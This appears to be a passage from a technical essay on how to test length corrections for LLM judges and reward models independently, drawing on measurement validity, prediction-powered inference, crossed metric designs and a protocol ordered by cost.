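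Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, repeated the check with real patients withheld from the generator. They included their own research group's method, SMOTEFUNA, which keeps a synthetic patient only if it passes the standard check, so its error on that check is zero by construction. Against the withheld patients, 31% of its synthetic patients failed on a diabetes dataset, 49% on a heart-disease dataset and 88% on a thoracic surgery dataset. The last figure is an upper bound because only 35 patients from the rare class were withheld.

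A synthetic patient fails this check when patients like it more often belong to the common class, which doesn't mean it is unrealistic. Real patients from the rare class failed too, at rates from 18% to 84% across six datasets, so much of the problem comes from overlap between the classes and not from SMOTEFUNA. The standard check still missed the problem, and it could mislead a researcher choosing between methods. SMOTEFUNA did better than SMOTE, the best-known method of this kind, on the standard check but worse against withheld patients on the hardest dataset.

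### How close the parallel is

Nobody had to cheat in any of these cases, and the reported improvements were real by the original measures. The problems became visible through information those measures left out, such as a word's neighbours, human ratings, simulated effects or withheld patients.

The cases differ in how directly the method changes what its metric measures. SMOTEFUNA can't fail the standard check, and Hard-Debiased removes almost exactly what its metric detects. A length correction in training doesn't guarantee a high length-controlled win rate. Kim and colleagues' version of *ODIN* wrote short answers and still had a low one. A rise in that win rate is therefore better evidence than a zero projection on the gender direction, though the translation results show that a metric can mislead even when it doesn't guarantee a pass.

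The word-embedding methods left too much gender information behind, but a length correction can also err by removing useful content, which a test for leftover length effects would miss. The chest-tube example is closer to this second error because it shows how equal averages can hide a penalty within each group.

Treatment-effect estimation has the most similar statistical problem, because a length-controlled win rate also estimates something nobody observed, the judge's verdict at equal length. But Curth and van der Schaar were choosing among ten finished estimators, whereas preference training keeps changing the model to raise its reward. They could also simulate patients with known treatment effects, but a simulation of answer quality would have to assume how much an extra paragraph is worth to a reader, which is the quantity in dispute.

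## How can a correction be tested independently?

A test of a length correction is independent if a false assumption shared by the training and the original evaluation would not also bias the test in the same direction. A second length-controlled benchmark often fails that standard, even with new prompts and a new judge. Ideally, a test differs from the training in its assumptions, data and judge.

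Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish reliability, the agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, the agreement between very different ways. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they cite, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The 0.74 probably reflects how children rate each other more than it reflects courtesy or honesty. Similarly, two length-controlled scores can agree because both subtract length.

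Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, which we can estimate for judges. If the errors of $n$ judges correlate at $\rho$ on average, their votes carry about as much information as those of $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. Using this formula, Hossain and colleagues found that ten judges built from small models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and three frontier judges from different companies were equivalent to 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Adding more LLM judges is therefore a poor substitute for a different kind of evidence.

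### Score and length on one chart

*ODIN* replaces the single corrected score with a chart of raw score against average length. The researchers trained many versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with each method, varying settings such as the penalty on drifting from the starting model. GPT-4 then compared their answers with the starting model's. The researchers drew each method's Pareto front, the best score the method reached at each length. A method is better if its front is higher at the same length.

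*ODIN*'s front was above the ordinary reward model's wherever answers averaged at least 210 tokens. The ordinary reward model had a larger search, which included runs with a length penalty. This would have favored it, because a front consists of the highest scores and a method with more runs has more chances to score high by chance. With 300 prompts, the standard error of one score could be as high as 5.8 points on *ODIN*'s scale.

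This test needs no length coefficient because it compares models at equal average length. The models' lengths can still differ on individual prompts, for example if one writes long itineraries and the other writes long definitions. The judge's other biases also remain. And a comparison at 240 tokens doesn't show whether shortening responses from 400 tokens to 240 lost anything, which users would often want to know. Testing that requires comparing responses of different lengths, which reintroduces the length bias.

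### Several corrections of the same verdicts

Another test is to refit the evaluation correction with different curves, such as the plain difference in tokens, the relative difference, AlpacaEval's tanh and a smoothed curve. This takes much less work because it needs no new answers or verdicts. If a method leads by five points with one curve and trails by one with another, the result to report is a range from −1 to +5.

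The choice of correction can matter a lot. When Huang and colleagues compared concise and detailed prompts, the relative spread for the reward model FsfairX was 20% with a linear penalty, 13% with AlpacaEval's regression and 10% with their own smoothed curve. For another reward model, Eurus, the spreads were 38%, 18% and 12%.

A narrow range isn't much comfort, though, because all these curves treat length as worthless. To vary that assumption, we can subtract only part of the estimated length effect. Suppose a trained model leads the uncorrected one by $L_0$ points on the raw win rate and by $L_1$ on the length-controlled one. If we interpolate in a straight line between the two, the models tie when the share of the length effect that we subtract is

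$$s^* = \frac{-L_0}{L_1 - L_0}$$

In the first experiment on this subject, by Liu and colleagues, the length penalty gave $L_0 = -7.3$ and $L_1 = +5.0$, so $s^* = 7.3 / 12.3 = 0.59$. The penalty helped if more than about 59% of the estimated length effect was bias, and did harm if less was. I find this threshold more informative than either win rate alone, and anyone can compute it from two published numbers per model. It assumes that the same share applies to both models and that the length effect was well estimated.

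### Pairs where length helps and pairs where it hurts

For reward models, researchers can split labelled pairs into those where the better answer is longer and those where it is shorter. A preference for length raises accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second.

Suppose the better answer always leads by 1 in log-odds on quality, the bias adds 1 to whichever answer is longer, and the better answer is longer in half of the pairs. Accuracy is then 88% on that half and 50% on the other, for an average of 69%. Removing the bias gives 73% on both halves. Correcting by twice the right amount gives 50% where the better answer is longer and 88% where it is shorter, so the average is 69% again. The average therefore peaks when the bias is zero, and the gap between the halves shows the direction of any remaining bias. A perfect correction still lowers accuracy from 88% to 73% on the half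 where the better answer is longer.

This assumes that the labels are right and that the quality gaps are similar in both halves. If the labellers favoured length, the average would peak in the wrong place.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports results in this form for three corrections. The first is the paper's own method, which identifies neurons, the individual units inside a reward model, whose activity tracks one of five surface features: length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. When the model scores an answer, the method replaces the activity of those neurons with its median over 500 validation examples. It aims for a controlled direct effect, as AlpacaEval does, but holds neurons fixed instead of length. The other two corrections are a penalty per character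 and the smoothed-curve calibration of Huang and colleagues.

The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a test set that separates pairs by style. FsfairX has about 7 billion parameters and GRM has 2 billion.

| Reward model | Correction | Better answer more stylish | Better answer plainer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 69.1% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 71.0% |
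| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| FsfairX | Neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 67.6% |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| GRM | Neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% | 66.9% |

Calibration turned FsfairX's strong preference for style into a clear preference against it. The model's overall benchmark score was 71.3% both before and after, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the reversal. The same method brought GRM close to neutral on style.

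Shinoda and colleagues count it in the neuron method's favour that accuracy didn't fall where style or length had helped. For FsfairX, a simpler explanation is that the method did very little. On RewardBench pairs split by length, it changed accuracy on each half by about 0.1 points, or roughly one pair. When they used FsfairX to label training data, the preferred answer was the longer one 63.2% of the time without the method and 63.4% with it.

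Shinoda and colleagues also report the raw win rates that were missing for post-hoc calibration. They repeated Huang and colleagues' training with the same two language models and one of the same reward models. The table shows the change from the ordinary reward to the calibrated one, along with the break-even share from the formula above.

| Setting | Length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Break-even share |
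|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 2,193 → 2,119 | 47.5% → 47.6% | 37.5% → 39.8% | Ahead at any share |
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 2,368 → 1,929 | 49.7% → 47.1% | 37.8% → 43.1% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 1,779 → 1,659 | 57.2% → 55.6% | 58.8% → 59.9% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 1,931 → 1,522 | 58.6% → 51.3% | 55.3% → 60.6% | 58% |

A rise in the raw rate would support calibration, but the rate fell in three of the four settings. Calibration may still have helped if enough of the length effect was bias. The plain penalty's break-even shares range from 31% to 72% in the same four settings. With the neuron method, the raw rate rose in three settings, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Two of those rises came with FsfairX, whose judgements the method had barely changed, so I would attribute them to ordinary variation between training runs.

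### Changing length on purpose

All the tests so far use whatever lengths the models produced. Researchers can also change the length themselves and see how that affects the metric.

The easiest way is to prompt the model trained without the correction to be brief, until its answers are about as long as the corrected model's. The instruction teaches the model nothing, so on a metric that removes the effect of length, its score should not rise, and should fall if the model leaves out useful content. Say the uncorrected model scores 45.5%, the corrected one 50.5%, and the uncorrected one told to be brief 49%. Then a prompt could have produced 3.5 of the 5 points gained. This control can fail in practice, since the prompts that Dubois and colleagues tried moved one model's corrected score by nearly ten points.

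Models often miss a requested length on the first draft. Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries of a given length and counted how many first drafts came within 10% of it. The best model, GPT-OSS-120b, did so in 60% of its drafts, and the worst, GLM-4.5-Air, in only 7%. The researchers had to send drafts back for revision, up to 100 times per article. Shortening an answer can also improve it by removing padding, so a small gain for the control doesn't prove that the metric is wrong.

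The control also works in the other direction, with padded answers, which the judge should not prefer. Soumik also tested answers cut off partway. These are necessary because a judge that ignored both length and quality would pass the padding test, but it would pick the complete answer over the truncated one only half the time.

A more careful version of the test rewrites existing answers, choosing at random which ones to lengthen. Because the choice is random, a model's tendency to write more on subjects it handles well can't distort the result. The remaining problem is how to change an answer's length without changing anything else about it.

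Reber and colleagues showed how much the rewriter's side effects can matter by testing a feature that should barely affect a reward model's score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to begin or not begin with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, so comparing originals with rewrites made an opening vowel appear to lower the score. Their method compares two rewrites instead, and it found an effect near zero.

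The proof that this works needs two assumptions. The first is that the side effects are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for length. Shortening an answer can delete a fact, and lengthening it again may not restore that fact. The second is that side effects add to the reward without interacting with the attribute under study. The corrections being tested also assume this additivity, so the test isn't fully independent of them.

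With this method, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on several reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They also tested a reward model designed to fix several of FsfairX's biases, including length. Its length bias fell less than the simple comparison implied, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

People can check whether a rewrite kept the content. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science graduate students compared 250 answers with wordier versions to make sure the rewriting hadn't made the answers worse. Three students rated each pair. In a test of length bias, it matters just as much whether the rewriting made the answers better, because a judge that prefers a longer answer when it is better isn't biased.

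### Planting a bias

A researcher can test a correction in a simulation by setting the true effect of length, which nobody knows for real answers. For example, the researcher can measure each answer's quality by counting the required facts it includes, then add a chosen length bias to that count to create a judge's score. Training and evaluation use only the score, and the researcher can compare the result with the count.

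The planted bias should have a shape that neither correction assumes. A linear bias would favor a linear penalty, and a tanh-shaped bias would favor AlpacaEval's correction. A fairer test would use a bias that jumps suddenly at 300 tokens, or one that appears only on some kinds of prompt.

A version with no bias is also worth running. In this version, longer answers score higher only because they contain more facts, so a length correction should do nothing. If the corrected training removes facts and the corrected metric still goes up, the size of that rise directly measures the inflation. I don't know of a published length correction that has been tested this way.

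A simulation can show that a correction fails under given conditions, but not that real judges meet those conditions. Curth and van der Schaar's results on treatment effects showed that the best method depends on which conditions are simulated.

### Answer keys

When a question has a known answer, a judge's preference for length doesn't affect the score. *ODIN* used four benchmarks of such questions to compare models matched for answer length, so length couldn't explain a difference in scores either. With answers averaging 230 tokens, the model trained with *ODIN* scored 34.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, against 33.9% with the ordinary reward model. Scores on the other three benchmarks differed by less than half a point. Shinoda and colleagues found that their neuron method raised TruthfulQA scores in three of four settings, by at most one point. These differences are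 small and mainly show that the corrections did no damage.

Benchmarks like these can't detect lost explanations, so a checklist would measure the likely harm more directly. *Remembered as Brief* counted how many decision-critical items remained when a model shortened its answers, and the same count would work before and after training with a length penalty. Someone has to write the list for each prompt without seeing the answers. The list then depends on that person's view of what a reader needs, but not on a length coefficient.

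### Blind comparison by people

*ODIN* also included a small human study. Eight college students compared answers from models trained with *ODIN* and with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. The researchers matched the models' average answer lengths at three levels, used 60 prompts at each level and randomised the position of the answers. The students preferred *ODIN*'s answers at all three lengths. Their guidelines included brevity as a consideration, which would be a problem in a comparison of long and short answers but matters less when the lengths match.

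Sixty prompts is a small sample. If a new model's true win rate is 55%, a test needs about 780 human verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate is above 50%. Few papers on length correction include that many.

Prediction-powered inference makes a small number of human verdicts go further. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of cheap predictions with a small set of trusted labels. In this case the prediction $f$ is the LLM judge's verdict and the label $Y$ is a person's. The judge scores $N$ comparisons, and people also score $n$ others from the same pool:

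$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)}_{\text{judge's win rate}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)}_{\text{judge minus people}}$$

The second term, called the rectifier, estimates the difference between the judge's win rate and the human one. Suppose the judge gives a new model a 55% win rate over 4,000 comparisons. On 200 others, chosen at random, the judge gives it 56% and people give it 49%. The judge's rate is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 55 − 7 = 48%, a slight loss instead of a win.

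This approach requires no theory of why the judge was too generous. The cause could be length, confident prose or something nobody has identified, and the bias could have any shape. The approach therefore suits the problem better than any regression on length.

The precision depends on how well the judge predicts individual verdicts. The 95% margin of error for the estimate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f - Y)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

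If the judge disagrees with people on a fifth of comparisons, this gives ±6.3 points, hardly better than the ±6.9 from the 200 human verdicts alone. With more disagreement, it can be worse than using people alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight $\lambda$ chosen from the data. A useless judge gets a weight near zero. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even when the metric (here, the judge) is biased.

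*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision on their own. For the example above:

| Estimate | 95% margin of error | Effective number of human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human verdicts only | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| Judge plus people, full weight | ±6.3 points | 241 |
| Judge plus people, tuned weight | ±5.6 points | 308 |

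So the judge helps here about as much as a hundred extra human verdicts would. That is a useful addition to 200 verdicts, but much less than having thousands.

The method depends heavily on how researchers choose which items people label. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, took a dataset in which users had rated every response and sampled the rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. When they analysed the sample as if it were random, the estimates were biased, and collecting more labels didn't help. Prediction-powered inference doesn't correct this bias. Researchers who collect labels only for pairs with a large difference in length, or only for those on which judges disagree, would have the same problem unless they know each pair's chance of selection and weight for it. Researchers who use the ordinary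 confidence interval also need to fix the number of labels in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models are compared next.

The rectifier applies only to the comparison on which people measured it. A model trained with a new length penalty writes differently, so the judge's error may also differ, and measuring it requires new human labels.

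The estimate also depends on the raters' preferences. If they overvalue length, the win rate will be too high for models that write longer responses. Matching the lengths of the responses, as Hu and colleagues did for AdapAlpaca, reduces this bias, and so does asking raters to check specific content before they choose.

### A crossed design

Suppose two research groups each have their own way of correcting for length, and each uses it in both a training method and a metric. Each group's method does best on that group's metric. The scores are win rates against the same uncorrected model, so 50 means no improvement.

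| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 56 | 52 |
| Method B | 53 | 55 |

Groups A and B could each truthfully publish that their method wins by 3 points on their own metric, but averaged over both metrics the methods tie at 54. The methods average (56 + 55) / 2 = 55.5 on their own group's metric and (52 + 53) / 2 = 52.5 on the other group's. The 3-point difference is the average advantage a method has on its own group's metric. A metric that scores every method higher by the same amount doesn't affect this difference, because each metric appears once on each side of the subtraction. With 805 prompts, the standard error would be about 1.8 points if the four scores were independent. It is probably smaller because both metrics score the same answers, but the 3 points could still be partly noise.

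Discarding the 3-point advantage that methods have on their own metrics doesn't remove errors that both metrics share. Each method beats the uncorrected model even on the other group's metric, where the average score is 52.5. But suppose both metrics count lost content as removed bias, and this adds 3 points to all four scores. The true scores are then 53, 49, 50 and 52. The advantage on a method's own metric is still 3 points, and the average on the other group's metric drops to 49.5, slightly worse than no correction.

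Campbell and Fiske described the same problem for correlations. If two methods of measurement overlap, every correlation between them rises, including those meant to demonstrate validity. They concluded that in practice we may have to settle for evidence of relative validity. In the crossed design, that means we can learn how much more a method gains from its own metric than from the other one, but not how much it gains from both.

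Estimating the shared inflation requires a third set of scores from an outside source, such as a blind human comparison. If people gave method A 49 and method B 50, the average would be 49.5. Subtracting that from 52.5 would give an estimated shared inflation of 3 points.

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had models write up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and used one neural metric to pick the best. They left that metric out of the evaluation to avoid metric interference. For Icelandic, scores on every neural metric in the evaluation rose steadily as the number of candidates grew. Yet many of the translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, and none of these metrics detected this. Scores on two older metrics that count matching text fell for every model but the largest.

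A metric that disagrees with the others isn't always right, though. For Japanese, a small model with 1,024 candidates never scored above a larger model with one on the text-matching metrics, but human raters gave the 7-billion-parameter model an average of 67.4 with 1,024 candidates, compared with 60.2 for a single translation from the 14-billion-parameter model. So people need to check the output when metrics disagree.

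### A protocol in order of cost

A team that has trained a model with a length correction could work through these steps until the money runs out.

1. Publish the raw and length-controlled win rates, the average lengths, the range over several correction curves and the break-even share. This uses verdicts the team already has.
2. Split existing preference pairs by which answer is longer and report the reward model's accuracy on each half. Run benchmarks with answer keys. Neither needs new human labels.
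3. Tell the uncorrected model to be brief and score it on the same metric. On AlpacaEval this means 805 new answers and one more run of the judge.
4. Rewrite answers to change their length, and have people check a sample for lost or added content. The rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.
5. Ask people to compare a few hundred randomly chosen pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer, and combine their verdicts with the judge's. At three raters per pair and three minutes per rating, 200 pairs take 30 hours.
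6. Train several versions of each method to draw the trade-off curve, and repeat the training with a planted bias. Both mean many training runs, so they suit a paper that proposes a general method better than one that releases a single model.

The steps are ordered by cost, not by value. If I could have only one result beyond the first step, I would choose the human comparison, because it is the only one that covers useful content and doesn't need an estimate of the length effect.

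Teams that can use only the shared metric can still report everything in the first step and limit their claim to what the metric measures. For example, they can accurately say that the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by five points. To claim that the penalty improved the answers, they also need a premise about how much of the length effect is bias. The paper should state that premise next to the score, along with the share of the length effect attributed to bias at which the conclusion would reverse.
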